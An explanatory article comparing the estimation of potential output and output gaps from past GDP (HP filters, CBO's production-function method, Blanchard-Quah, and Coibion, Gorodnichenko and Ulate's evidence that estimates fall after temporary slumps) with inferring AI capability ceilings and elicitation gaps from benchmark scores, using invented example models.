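# Estimating AI capability ceilings from past benchmark scores, compared with estimating potential output from past GDP

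## What are potential output, the output gap and a capability ceiling?

Potential output is the amount an economy can produce for a sustained period without pushing inflation up. Nobody can observe it, so economists infer it, largely from past gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. People who evaluate AI models have a similar-looking problem. They want to know what a model can do, but they have only test scores, each obtained with particular instructions, tools and computing budgets, and a better setup might have produced higher scores.

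Some economists think standard estimates of potential output are too low after a long slump. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2018), in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output*, argue that official estimates gradually fall after temporary drops in output that do no lasting damage to productive capacity. Estimates of AI capability also rely on past performance, so they might have the same flaw, though they might not, because test scores are very different from GDP. The two literatures developed separately and use words like "gap" and "ceiling" in several senses, so any comparison must first distinguish those senses.

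### Potential output

The idea of a natural level of output goes back at least to Knut Wicksell in 1898, but the working definition comes from a paper that the American economist Arthur Okun presented to the American Statistical Association in 1962. Okun asked how much an economy could produce under full employment. As Coibion and colleagues recount, he called potential output a "supply concept", a measure of productive capacity, but he meant the amount an economy could produce without generating inflationary pressure, not the most it could produce.

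Those two quantities can be far apart. A country could raise its output for some months by cancelling holidays, adding night shifts and skipping maintenance. *Understanding Potential GDP and the Output Gap* (2021), an explainer from the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional branches, says "sustainable" output means that workers and machines are fully employed at normal levels, not that people work 18-hour days or factories never stop.

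To calculate potential output, Okun took full employment to mean an unemployment rate of 4 percent. Fontanari, Palumbo and Salvatori (2019), in *Potential Output in Theory and Practice*, stress that this was a policy target and that Okun did not calculate it from inflation data. Economists at the time put "true" full employment nearer 3 percent unemployment, and the extra point left a margin against inflation. Okun conceded that economists had no clear criterion for how much price pressure was tolerable. By his rule of thumb, one point of unemployment corresponded to about 3 percent of output, so a 3 percent unemployment target would have raised his estimate of potential output by roughly 3 percent, with no change in workers or factories.

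Okun also called potential output a short-run concept. Fontanari and colleagues explain that the calculation takes the installed plant and technology in each period as given. It leaves out the factories firms would have built, or the techniques they would have adopted, if demand had been stronger in earlier years.

Official definitions still broadly follow Okun's. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies the US Congress with economic estimates, describes potential GDP as the economy's "maximum sustainable output" in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026). The word "maximum" can mislead, because output can exceed potential for a time, though this strains capacity and raises the risk of inflation. Potential is therefore not a technical ceiling (CBO, 2015). CBO estimates that US output averaged about 1.8 percent above potential from early 1961 to the autumn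 of 1970.

### The output gap

The output gap is the distance between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce, as a percentage of the latter:

$$\text{output gap} = 100 \times \frac{\text{actual output} - \text{potential output}}{\text{potential output}}$$

If an economy has a potential output of 1,000 billion dollars a year but produces 960 billion, its output gap is 100 × (960 − 1,000) / 1,000, or −4 percent. A negative gap means the economy has slack, with people out of work and machines idle, while a positive gap means it is producing more than it can sustain.

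CBO estimated that the US output gap averaged −4.7 percent between the trough of the Great Recession in mid-2009 and the third quarter of 2014. Gaps are much smaller in calmer years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the 2025 gap at zero for the United States and −1 percent for China, according to a column by Guan Tao (2026) in the business outlet Yicai. An error of one or two percent in potential output is therefore large compared with the gap itself.

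### Benchmarks, elicitation and three kinds of ceiling

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A score is a model's result on the benchmark, usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Scores depend on the benchmark's difficulty as well as on the model, so the same model might get 52 percent on one set of programming problems and 85 percent on an easier set. Latent capability is the ability presumed to lie behind both scores. Evaluators cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from scores.

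Scores also depend on elicitation, which is everything an evaluator does to get performance out of a model. Elicitation can be as simple as rewording the instructions. It can also mean giving the model tools, such as a way to run its own code, allowing longer reasoning or repeated attempts, or fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the task.

People use "ceiling" to mean at least three different things, all of which can be illustrated with an invented model, Heron. Suppose Heron is tested on a benchmark of 200 programming problems. With plain instructions and one attempt at each problem, it solves 104, or 52 percent. An evaluator then rewrites the instructions, lets Heron run its code against sample inputs, and allows up to 10 dollars of computing per problem. Heron now solves 142, or 71 percent. Suppose also that no other setup within that budget would do better.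 Then 71 percent is Heron's capability ceiling on this benchmark, the best performance that one fixed model could reach with the best elicitation within a stated budget. The first test's elicitation gap is the difference between its score and the ceiling, 19 percentage points.

Nobody can safely make that assumption about a real model. Evaluators know the best result among the setups they tried, but an untried setup may beat it. Unless luck or faulty grading inflated it, the best result so far is a lower bound on the ceiling.

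If a rival model, Kestrel, solves at most 166 of the problems (83 percent) within the same budget, and no other model does better, then 83 percent is the frontier, the best performance available from any model at a given date. We can learn little about the frontier from Heron's ceiling. A stronger model appearing next month would raise the frontier but leave Heron's ceiling unchanged.

The last kind of ceiling is the test limit, the level of ability above which a test no longer distinguishes between models. Suppose that 16 of the 200 problems have wrong answer keys, so that a model which solves every sound problem scores only 92 percent. Two models that can both do this get the same score, even if one of them could also solve far harder problems than any in the set. A benchmark is saturated when the best models have reached its test limit. Kestrel has not reached the limit here. If it had,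 its score would give only a lower bound on its ability. Repairing the answer keys or adding harder problems would raise the test limit without changing the models.

A capability ceiling has to be defined for a stated budget. Fine-tuning changes a model, and an evaluator with unlimited fine-tuning would in effect be training a new one, so "the best Heron could do" would have no definite meaning. The budget plays roughly the same role as the inflation condition in Okun's definition of potential output. Both make a vague maximum more definite by adding a condition, and both involve some choice about where to set the limit.

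### One form for both problems

Jahan and Mahmud, in *The Output Gap*, an IMF primer, note that the various methods of estimating potential output all assume that output divides into a trend and a cycle. They read the trend as potential output and the cycle as the gap. With a change of sign, the same division can describe a test score:

$$y = y^* - s$$

Here $y$ is the observed level, $y^*$ is the level that cannot be observed, and $s$ is how far $y$ falls below $y^*$. Applying the equation to AI is a way to compare the two cases, and its terms stand for different things in each.

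| | An economy | One AI model | The AI frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, $y$ | Actual GDP | Score with a given setup | Best score on record at a date |
| Unobserved level, $y^*$ | Potential output | Capability ceiling for a stated budget | Best performance available from any model at that date |
| Shortfall, $s$ | Potential minus actual output | Elicitation gap | Performance missed through weak elicitation or untested models |

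The table has two AI columns because economists follow a single economy over time, while a trained model stays fixed until another replaces it. The middle column is for questions about how much a particular test missed, and the last is for questions about trends.

Unlike an economy, whose output can exceed potential for a while, a model cannot have a negative shortfall, because its ceiling is the best result over all the setups within the budget, including the one the evaluator used. A measured score can still exceed the ceiling by chance. On 200 problems, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the equation describes the score a model would average over many similar tests. The equation also assumes that the test is not saturated. Beyond the test's limit, part of the missing performance is due to the test, and better elicitation could not recover it.

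Anyone who estimates the unobserved level has to add an estimated shortfall to the observed figure. Writing estimates with hats, $\hat{y}^* = y + \hat{s}$, and subtracting the true values gives

$$\hat{y}^* - y^* = \hat{s} - s$$

If the observed figure is correct, underestimating the shortfall makes an estimate of potential output or of a capability ceiling too low by the same amount. An evaluator who reports Heron's 52 percent as the most Heron can do assumes the shortfall is zero when it is 19 points, and so underestimates the ceiling by 19 points.

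### Which way an error points

Because the output gap subtracts potential from actual output, an error in potential shows up in the gap with the opposite sign. In the economy above, actual output was 960 and true potential 1,000:

| Estimate of potential output | Estimated output gap | How the slump looks |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | +1.1% | Like a boom |
| 980 | −2.0% | Milder than it is |
| 1,000 | −4.0% | As it is |
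| 1,020 | −5.9% | Worse than it is |

If potential output is estimated too low, the estimated output gap will be too high, meaning less negative than it should be or even positive. An output gap that is "biased downward" makes a slump look worse than it is. When actual output is known, this means potential output was estimated too high.

Published work does not define the gap consistently. *Labor Force Structure, Potential Output, and Productivity* (1971) defines it the other way round, as potential minus actual output, so that a slump gives a positive number. Fontanari and colleagues do the same in one of their equations, and they note that Okun expressed the gap as a share of actual output, which would make the 4 percent above 4.2 percent. Barkema, Gudmundsson and Mrkaic (2020) mix the usages within a single paper, *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About Output Gaps?* They write in their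 introduction that an underestimated gap leads to policy that is too loose, which fits the signed definition because the estimate shows more slack than there is. In a later footnote, they describe economists who wanted looser policy as having found gap estimates "too low", which there has to mean too small in size.

In the same paper, the IMF's output gap estimates for European countries averaged −1.07 percent when first made and −0.24 percent in their final version. These figures are easy to misread because a more negative gap means more slack, so the first estimates showed more slack than the final ones. The revision alone does not establish which were more accurate, since the final figures are also estimates. It is safer to use "too low" only for potential output or a capability ceiling, and to describe errors in the gap by whether they make a slump look milder or worse.

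In a policy brief for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate point out that underestimating potential output can lead a central bank to hold back growth the economy could have sustained, while overestimating it can lead to severe inflation.

### Level and slope

An estimate can also be wrong about the level of a series or, separately, about its growth rate. Suppose true potential output is 1,000 this year and grows by 2 percent a year. One forecaster starts too low, at 980, but gets the growth rate right. Another starts correctly at 1,000 but expects growth of 1.8 percent. After ten years, true potential output is 1,219 and both forecasts are 1,195. From then on, the first forecast stays 2 percent too low, while the second falls further below true potential output every year.

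CBO projects that US potential GDP will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. These growth rates could be right even if CBO has misjudged the current level of potential GDP.

Suppose the best score on an AI benchmark is 40 percent one year, 50 percent the next and 60 percent the year after. How much the capability ceiling changed over that time depends on how the gap between the ceiling and the best score changed.

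| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | True gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 40 | 50 | 60 | |
| Frontier if the shortfall stays at 15 points | 55 | 65 | 75 | 10 |
| Frontier if the shortfall grows from 10 to 20 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 15 |
| Frontier if the shortfall shrinks from 20 to 10 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 5 |

The scores are below the frontier in every case, and they rise by 10 points a year. If the shortfall is constant, the frontier rises at the same rate, so the trend in scores is right although each score is too low. The scores understate progress if the shortfall grows. They overstate it if the shortfall shrinks, perhaps because evaluators are getting better at elicitation, although each score is still too low.

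## How is potential output inferred from past GDP?

Potential output can't be determined from GDP alone. If GDP is 960 billion dollars, potential output could be 1,000 billion, with the economy in a slump, or 960 billion, with no slump. Every method therefore adds an assumption that doesn't come from the GDP data, for example that potential output grows smoothly, or that inflation falls when workers and machines stand idle.

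The crudest assumption is that potential output has always grown at one rate. Steady growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so an analyst can fit a line to the logarithm of GDP and treat it as potential output. Guisinger, Owyang and Shell (2018) did this in *Comparing Measures of Potential Output*, using US data from 1950 to 2015. Their line lies above actual output for much of the middle of the period and well below it at both ends, which would mean a very long slump between two large booms. This pattern appears because the method fits a single growth rate to all 65 years.

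### The Hodrick-Prescott filter

The filter that economists Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott published in 1997 (the HP filter) lets the growth rate drift. Write $y_t$ for the logarithm of output in quarter $t$ and $y_t^*$ for its trend. The filter picks the whole trend series at once so as to minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(y_t-y_t^*\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\left[\left(y_{t+1}^*-y_t^*\right)-\left(y_t^*-y_{t-1}^*\right)\right]^2$$

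The first sum grows when the trend differs more from actual output, and the second grows when the trend's growth rate changes from one quarter to the next. The smoothing parameter, $\lambda$, sets the weight on the second sum. At $\lambda=0$, the trend follows output exactly, so the gap is always zero. As $\lambda$ rises, the trend bends less, until it is a straight line again.

The filter's only inputs are past GDP and a value for $\lambda$, and the theory behind it offers little help in choosing $\lambda$. *A Summary of Alternative Methods for Estimating Potential GDP* (Arnold, 2004), a CBO background paper, uses the conventional 1,600 for quarterly data. Coibion and colleagues use 500,000 in their main comparison and try values from 1,600 to 2 million in their appendix.

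Arnold's main objection is that the filter estimates trend output rather than potential output, because the calculation doesn't use inflation or any other measure of capacity. The trend also slows in every recession and speeds up afterwards, although an estimate of capacity should exclude the business cycle. Guisinger and colleagues add that the filter suits a series whose growth rate drifts without returning to a stable average, and that on other series it can produce swings in the trend that are not in the economy.

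### The end-of-sample problem

In the middle of a long series, the filter uses data from before and after each quarter. If output dipped one year and recovered the next, the later figures hold the trend up, and the dip appears as output below trend. The latest quarter has no later figures, so the filter cannot distinguish a temporary dip from the start of a lasting decline. With $\lambda=1{,}600$, the latest quarter has a weight of about 20 percent in its own trend value, compared with less than 6 percent for a quarter deep inside the series. The trend estimate is therefore most sensitive to a single GDP figure in the latest quarter, which is the one policymakers care about most.

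Economists call a filter two-sided if it uses data from after the date in question. To find out what it would have shown at the time, an analyst runs it one-sided, applying it to data that end in, say, early 2008, keeping only the final trend value, then adding the next quarter and repeating. A proper real-time estimate also uses the GDP figures as they stood then, since statistical agencies keep revising them, especially those for the recent past. Arnold describes the end-of-sample problem as common to every method of estimating potential output, though it is severe for filters.

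### A slump that does not end

Suppose true potential output grows by 2 percent a year, and actual output has matched it for a long time. Output then drops 6 percent below potential and grows by 2 percent a year from that lower level. Each year, an analyst who has only the GDP figures raises last year's estimate of potential by 2 percent, then moves it a quarter of the way towards actual output.

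The estimate starts 6 percent above output and comes down each year by a quarter of the remaining gap. The estimated gap is therefore −4.5 percent after one year and $-6\times0.75^n$ percent after $n$ years.

| Year of the slump | True gap | Estimated gap | Error in estimated potential | Estimated growth of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.0% | −4.5% | −1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | −6.0% | −3.4% | −2.6% | 0.9% |
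| 3 | −6.0% | −2.5% | −3.5% | 1.2% |
| 4 | −6.0% | −1.9% | −4.1% | 1.4% |
| 5 | −6.0% | −1.4% | −4.6% | 1.5% |

By the end of the five years, the estimate misses about three quarters of the slump, even though the economy has not improved. The estimated growth rate is also too low, but it is returning to 2 percent. If output recovered fully in the sixth year, the same rule would put it 3.4 percent above potential.

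The rule is a simplification, but it behaves much like a filter. A one-sided HP filter with $\lambda=500{,}000$, run on quarterly data for this economy, gives gaps of −4.5, −3.5, −2.6, −1.8 and −1.1 percent at yearly intervals after the drop. With $\lambda=1{,}600$, the gap is −1.3 percent after one year and turns positive before the end of the second.

Later data do not correct the filter's estimate if the slump persists. With many years of data on either side of the drop, a two-sided filter draws its trend through the middle of it. Estimated output is then about 3 percent above trend just before the drop and about 3 percent below just after it, so the filter shows a boom that never happened and only half of the slump. A similar error may have affected estimates for the Great Recession. In the comparison by Guisinger and colleagues, the HP filter puts US output above potential for the first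 half of the recession and below it only until mid-2011, while CBO's estimate still has output below potential in 2016.

The analyst's rule would do better if the event behind the drop had destroyed 6 percent of the country's productive capacity. Potential output would then have fallen by 6 percent and the true gap would be zero, but the GDP figures would be exactly the same. The rule would return the same five estimates, but they would now overstate slack instead of understating it. No calculation on GDP alone can distinguish these two cases. Data on unemployment and inflation might, because in a slump people are out of work and firms have less reason to raise prices.

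### The production function method

CBO starts from the inputs to production, not from GDP as a whole. Arnold (2001), in *CBO's Method for Estimating Potential Output*, gives the equations. For the nonfarm business sector, about three quarters of the US economy at the time, output $Q$ depends on hours worked $L$, the services of the capital stock $K$, and total factor productivity $A$ (TFP), which covers whatever labour and capital do not explain:

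$$Q = A\,L^{0.7}K^{0.3}$$

The exponents are income shares. Owners of capital have received roughly 30 percent of US income since 1947, so CBO assumes that 1 percent more capital adds 0.3 percent to output. To get potential output, CBO replaces hours and TFP with the values they would have had without the business cycle. It does this in several steps:

1. CBO estimates the rate of unemployment at which inflation holds steady, which economists call the NAIRU (the nonaccelerating inflation rate of unemployment). The estimate comes from a Phillips curve, an equation that relates changes in inflation to unemployment. CBO's version also allows for oil price shocks, shifts in productivity and price controls.
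2. It fits an equation that explains the size of the labour force by the unemployment gap (unemployment minus the NAIRU) and by a time trend. The trend has a constant slope within each business cycle, but the slope may change at each peak.
3. It sets the unemployment gap in that equation to zero. The result is the potential labour force, the number of people who would have been working or looking for work if unemployment had been at the NAIRU.
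4. It subtracts the share of people that the NAIRU leaves unemployed, and multiplies by average weekly hours, adjusted in the same way, to get potential hours.
5. It calculates TFP as the part of output growth that hours and capital leave over, and removes the cycle from that too.
6. It puts potential hours, potential TFP and the actual capital stock back into the production function, and adds simpler estimates for government, farms, housing, and households and nonprofit institutions.

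The growth of potential output is then a weighted sum. For 1996 to 2000, Arnold gives growth of 1.4 percent a year in potential hours, 5.2 percent in capital and 1.5 percent in potential TFP. These contribute about 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5 percentage points, for a total of 4.0 percent a year. A filter might also have detected the acceleration in the late 1990s, but it could not have shown that much of it came from business investment.

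In the invented slump, this method can use unemployment data, which the filter does not. CBO puts the output gap at about twice the size of the unemployment gap, with the opposite sign, so output 6 percent below potential should come with unemployment about 3 points above the NAIRU. Setting the unemployment gap to zero adds the missing output back. If unemployment stays 3 points above the NAIRU for five years, the estimated output gap can stay at −6 percent throughout.

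But part of a long slump can still end up in potential output:

- **The NAIRU may move.** An analyst who sees high unemployment year after year may conclude that the NAIRU has risen. A rise of 1 point in the estimate would remove about 2 of the 6 points of slack. In 2004 Arnold thought few economists would claim to know the current NAIRU to within a percentage point, and found CBO's method much more sensitive to errors in how the NAIRU changes than to errors in its average level.
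- **People may stop looking for work.** They no longer count as unemployed. The equation allows for the usual number of discouraged workers, but if more leave than usual, the trend in the potential labour force bends down.
- **Firms may invest less.** CBO does not adjust capital for the cycle, because an idle machine can still produce. A machine that nobody bought cannot, and a capital stock 5 percent smaller means potential output about 1.5 percent lower. This is not an error if potential output takes existing plant as given, as Okun's did.
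- **TFP is a residual.** Any lost output that the unemployment gap fails to explain lands there, and from there it can enter the trend.

The breaks at business-cycle peaks make this more likely. A slump begins at a peak, so CBO may estimate a new slope for the years after the peak, and at first the only data for that estimate come from the slump and the recovery.

CBO's recent documents describe the same structure. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025), a presentation by one of the agency's economists, lists the potential labour force, capital services and potential TFP as the main ingredients. It refers readers to *Estimating and Projecting Potential Output Using CBO's Forecasting Growth Model* (Shackleton 2018) for the details. CBO has changed how it forecasts productivity. In 2015 it based its ten-year projections mainly on trends in the last full business cycle and the one then under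 way. By July 2025, according to Betz, it based its projection of long-run TFP growth on a weighted average over the past 25 years, then added the effects of policies or events unlike those in that period. Using such a long average limits how far one slump can pull down projected growth, but it does not correct the estimate of potential output's current level.

The agency is still working on this part of the model. Its autumn 2025 agenda for its outside economic advisers opened with a session on forecasting TFP growth (CBO, 2025). This forecast is important because CBO (2026) projects that potential output will grow more slowly after 2030, and attributes the slowdown to slower growth in potential output per member of the potential labour force.

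### Unobserved components and inflation

CBO uses inflation indirectly, to find the NAIRU. Other economists build it into the same statistical model as output. They begin with an unobserved-components model, which says how the trend and the cycle each behave. A common version, which Guisinger and colleagues fit to US data, is

$$y_t=y_t^*+c_t,\qquad y_t^*=\tau+y_{t-1}^*+\varepsilon_t,\qquad c_t=a_1c_{t-1}+a_2c_{t-2}+v_t$$

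The trend $y_t^*$ grows each quarter by $\tau$ plus a random shock $\varepsilon_t$, whose effect is permanent. The cycle $c_t$, which is the output gap, has its own shocks $v_t$, whose effects fade with time. A computer searches for the growth rate, fading pattern and typical shock sizes that make the observed GDP series most likely, then uses them to divide each surprise in GDP between trend and cycle.

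With GDP as the only input, this model has the same weakness as the HP filter, since a fall in output could belong to either part. A Phillips curve adds a second clue. In its simplest form,

$$\pi_t=\pi_{t-1}+\beta c_{t-1}+e_t$$

where $\pi_t$ is inflation, $\beta$ is a positive number and $e_t$ covers everything else that moves inflation. A negative gap should make inflation fall. If output drops and inflation falls with it, the model puts most of the drop into the cycle, and if inflation holds steady, it puts more into the trend.

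How well this works depends on $\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, so that each point of slack lowers inflation by 0.1 points a year. The 6 percent slump should then lower inflation by 3 points over five years, for example from 2 percent to −1 percent. If inflation falls only to 1.5 percent, an analyst relying on this equation alone would infer an average gap of about −1 percent. Because $\beta$ is so small, an unrelated 0.2-point change in inflation in one year would look like a 2-point change in the output gap.

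This difficulty has probably grown. In 2004 Arnold called the historical relationship between the unemployment gap and the change in inflation strong and fairly stable. By 2015 CBO described the effect of slack on inflation as imprecise, and weak in recent decades, partly because households and firms had come to expect steady inflation. If they expect 2 percent and set wages and prices accordingly, inflation may settle a little below 2 percent in a slump instead of falling year after year. Applying the simple equation to that steady inflation would wrongly imply that the gap had closed.

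Guisinger and colleagues found that adding inflation to their model considerably changed its estimates of the US output gap. The model without inflation shows output only slightly above potential before the 2007–09 recession. The model with inflation shows output above potential from the mid-1990s until the recession brought it back down. Both models show output falling further below potential during the recovery, while the HP filter and CBO's estimate show the gap closing. The estimates therefore depend on each method's assumptions, even when the GDP series is the same.

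Official institutions often combine methods. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, use their own judgement to pool several estimates. Coibion and colleagues describe one of the models they consider, which draws on nine series, including unemployment, hours worked and inflation. IMF staff use HP filters and filters with several inputs, and also rely heavily on judgement. *Multivariate Filter Estimation of Potential Output for the United States* (Alichi, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2019) extends one of the IMF's filters to allow for hysteresis, in which a slump does lasting damage, in this case through the labour market.

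### The Blanchard-Quah method

Olivier Blanchard and Danny Quah proposed a different assumption in 1989. They supposed that two kinds of shock drive the economy, and that only one of them changes the level of output for good. They called the lasting kind supply shocks, such as a new technology, and the temporary kind demand shocks, such as a cut in interest rates. In symbols, output growth is

$$\Delta y_t=\mu+\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\left(a_j s_{t-j}+b_j d_{t-j}\right),\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}b_j=0$$

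where $\mu$ is average growth, $s$ and $d$ are the supply and demand shocks, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are their effects on growth $j$ quarters later. The effects of a shock on growth add up to its effect on the level of output. Setting the sum of the $b_j$ to zero therefore means that a demand shock may move output for years but eventually leaves it where it would have been.

To find the shocks, an analyst first predicts output growth and unemployment from the past values of both. The prediction errors in each quarter are mixtures of the two shocks, and four numbers describe the mixing. If the shocks are uncorrelated and have a standard size, the variances of the errors and the covariance between them give three equations. The long-run condition gives the fourth, so the analyst can solve for the four numbers and recover both series of shocks. Coibion and colleagues calculate potential output as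 the path output would have followed with only the supply shocks.

The method relies heavily on unemployment to distinguish demand shocks from supply shocks. If past falls in output that came with high unemployment usually reversed, the method will treat a new one as mainly temporary and leave its estimate of potential output about the same. In the 6 percent slump, the estimated gap would start out near its true size. But the estimated effects of a demand shock fade, so the method can only account for a slump that never ends by adding further shocks. If unemployment stays high, it will attribute the continuing slump to more negative demand shocks. If unemployment returns to normal while output does not, perhaps because people have given up looking for work, it will attribute the slump to supply shocks, and estimated potential output will fall.

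The long-run condition can also be false. If a demand slump destroys skills or holds back research, it may lower output permanently, and the method would classify it as a supply shock. That classification may be right for someone who wants to know what the economy can produce now, but it would be misleading about the cause of the loss and about whether stronger demand might have prevented it.

Other economists have applied the same idea to different data. Jordi Galí used labour productivity and hours worked, and John Cochrane used consumption. Consumption is informative because people tend to cut their spending less when they expect a fall in income to be temporary.

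### What each method assumes about the average gap

The methods also differ over whether booms and slumps cancel out.

| Method | Information besides GDP | Average output gap |
|---|---|---|
| HP filter | None, apart from the choice of $\lambda$ | Exactly zero over the sample, if two-sided |
| CBO's production function | Unemployment, hours, capital, and inflation through the NAIRU | Free to differ from zero |
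| Unobserved components with a Phillips curve | Inflation | Zero in the long run, but not in every sample |
| Blanchard-Quah | Unemployment, and the assumption that demand shocks fade | Zero in the long run |

The HP filter's gaps average zero because of its formula. Moving the whole trend up or down by the same amount does not change its growth rate, so the second sum stays the same. The trend therefore lies at the level that makes the first sum smallest, where the positive and negative gaps cancel. The Blanchard-Quah method tracks only changes in potential output, so it leaves the starting level open. Coibion and colleagues measure from the first quarter of 2007, when they think the gap was close to zero.

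CBO estimated that US output was about 0.5 percent below potential on average from 1961 to 2009, so its estimates do not average out in this way. Output averaged 1.4 percent above potential from late 1949 to 1974 and 1.2 percent below from 1975 to early 2009, and it averaged below potential in each of the five business cycles in the later period. CBO came to rely on this pattern in its ten-year projections. Its 2001 method had output return to potential by the end of the projection, but in 2015 it assumed that output would stay half a percent below.

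CBO was unsure why the average was negative. One possible reason is that prices and wages rise readily in a boom but fall slowly in a slump. Another is that central banks find it easier to restrain demand than to revive it. CBO also considered whether its estimates of potential output were too high, but found no clear evidence that they were. In 1987, 1997 and 2005, when unemployment was close to CBO's estimate of its long-run rate, the labour market had seemed sustainable, with no wage pressure that threatened to push inflation above the central bank's goal.

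If CBO is right, a two-sided HP filter fitted to 1975–2009 would put the trend about 1.2 percent below potential output on average, even with no error at the end of the sample. The filter would treat the economy's normal state as its potential, although that state included some slack.

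## Are estimates of potential output too low?

In 2007, CBO expected US output in 2017 to be about 13 percent higher than it turned out to be. Yet by early 2017, CBO estimated that the output gap was close to zero, because it had lowered its estimate of potential output year after year to nearly the level of actual output.

Coibion and colleagues, who describe these revisions in their policy brief, think CBO lowered its estimate of potential output too far. The economy may have lost productive capacity after 2008, or the slump may have lowered only the estimate, as in the invented slump above. GDP would be the same in either case, so they needed a different test.

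### How estimates react to temporary shocks

Suppose a central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates, and output falls for two years and then recovers. A good estimate of potential output should not change. But if a new technology permanently raises output, the estimate should rise immediately. Coibion and colleagues tested whether published estimates respond this way.

They collected real-time estimates from the Federal Reserve's staff (1987 to 2011), CBO (from 1991), the IMF (27 countries, 2003 to 2016) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (from 1989). They added private forecasts of growth six to ten years ahead, which the current business cycle should barely affect.

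For the United States they used six series of shocks, most of them from earlier research. The monetary series, for example, consists of interest rate decisions that the Federal Reserve's own forecasts cannot explain. For each series $\varepsilon$ they estimated

$$\Delta y_t=\alpha+\sum_{k=0}^{8}\phi_k\,\varepsilon_{t-k}+e_t$$

where $\Delta y_t$ is output growth in quarter $t$ and $\phi_k$ is the effect on growth $k$ quarters after the shock. Adding up the $\phi_k$ gives the effect on the level of output. They then ran the same regression with the estimated growth of potential output on the left, using the figure that the institution had at the time.

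| Shock | Effect on output | Federal Reserve staff's estimate of potential |
|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | Lasting rise | Barely moves at first, catches up after two years |
| Tax increase | Lasting fall | Barely moves at first, then falls as far as output |
| Cut in oil supply | Lasting fall | Rises |
| Interest rate increase | Temporary fall | Falls gradually and stays down |
| News of higher military spending | Temporary rise | Rises gradually and stays up |
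| Government spending above forecast | Temporary rise | Rises gradually and stays up |

So the estimates react too slowly to lasting changes and too strongly to temporary ones. The series contains only large changes in tax law, which the staff would have known about, so ignorance cannot explain the delay after tax increases. The oil result is less secure, because the rise in estimated potential disappears with a different form of the regression.

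The evidence on temporary shocks is stronger for some institutions than for others. Two years after each of the three shocks, the Federal Reserve staff's estimate had moved by an amount that would arise by chance less than 4 percent of the time. Coibion and colleagues' appendix shows no clear reaction to interest rate shocks in CBO's estimates of current potential, or in the private forecasts. CBO's estimates do react clearly to both kinds of spending shock, but part of that reaction might have been reasonable, because in CBO's shorter sample output itself was still higher two years after news of military spending. The IMF's estimates react to both interest rate and spending shocks, in a sample with many more observations.

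In a published comment on Coibion and colleagues, the econometrician Serena Ng questioned how much anyone can learn from two years of data. If 95 percent of the output gap carries over from each quarter to the next, a shock's effect takes 14 quarters to fall by half. At 98 percent, it takes 34 quarters. Ng simulated economies in which she knew which shocks were permanent. When the cycle was that persistent, a one-sided HP filter moved the estimated trend by about 0.4 percent for every temporary shock of 1 percent, even after ten years. When the cycle had no persistence, the filter moved it by 0.02 percent.

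This explains the finding more than it refutes it. Long slumps are the ones that estimates are most likely to mistake for lost capacity.

### Why a simple filter gives similar results

Coibion and colleagues reproduced most of the official estimates' reactions to shocks with a one-sided HP filter. They applied it to the GDP figures available in each quarter, and after most shocks the filtered trend moved much as the Federal Reserve staff's estimate did. The same was true of the OECD's and IMF's estimates, but private forecasters reacted more slowly than the filtered trend did.

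The filter uses only GDP, so it treats a fall in output the same way whatever caused it. Official estimates draw on much more data, but the inputs to a production function also need trends, and if analysts get those by smoothing recent history, the result can behave like smoothed GDP. Coibion and colleagues don't prove that this happened, and their tests reject the hypothesis that the filter's estimates and those of the Federal Reserve staff responded identically to interest rate shocks. Ng added that two series can respond alike and still differ in level.

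The Great Depression shows how badly a filter can estimate potential output in a long slump. Coibion and colleagues applied one to US data from the 1930s, using only the data up to each date. Depending on the smoothing parameter, the estimated output gap closed between 1934 and 1936. Output then surged, and the estimate of potential rose after it. If the filter was right in 1935, the country had lost a great deal of capacity and then regained it within a few years, which is hard to explain.

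### How large was the US gap in 2017?

A method that separates lasting from temporary shocks should avoid this error. When Coibion and colleagues applied the Blanchard-Quah method to real-time data, the resulting estimates of potential output reacted strongly to the three lasting shocks but not significantly to the three temporary ones. They concluded that the necessary information was available at the time but the official methods did not use it. Even with long hindsight, CBO's 2017 estimates for earlier years reacted to the temporary shocks.

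Coibion and colleagues then used the method and found that potential output had grown about 5 percent more than actual output between early 2007 and early 2017. A Phillips curve gave a similar answer, and methods based on labour productivity and on consumption gave more than 10 percent. In their policy brief, they put the shortfall at about 1.2 trillion dollars a year, or nearly 10,000 dollars per household.

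Unemployment was only 4.4 percent in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with so much slack. Coibion and colleagues replied that many people had stopped looking for work. They calculated that unemployment would have been 5.3 percent if participation in the labour force had fallen only as much as CBO expected before the recession. Factories were running at 77 percent of capacity, compared with an average of 81 percent from 1977 to 2007, and wages were growing slowly. They also pointed out that forecasters had lowered their estimates of the natural rate of unemployment, the rate consistent with steady inflation, from nearly 6 percent early in the recovery to just above 4 percent as unemployment fell. In the discussion of the paper, the labour economist Robert Hall disagreed that the fall in participation was a sign of slack, because full employment had not reversed it.

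Valerie Ramey, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, and the paper's other discussant, found the evidence about shocks convincing but called the estimate of the gap implausible. She updated it to the second quarter of 2018 and got a gap of −6.6 percent, wider than at the end of the recession. By her reckoning, a gap of −2 percent means unemployment is 1 point above its natural rate. Unemployment was 3.9 percent at the time, so the natural rate would have to be 0.6 percent, a level US unemployment did not fall to even during the Second World War.

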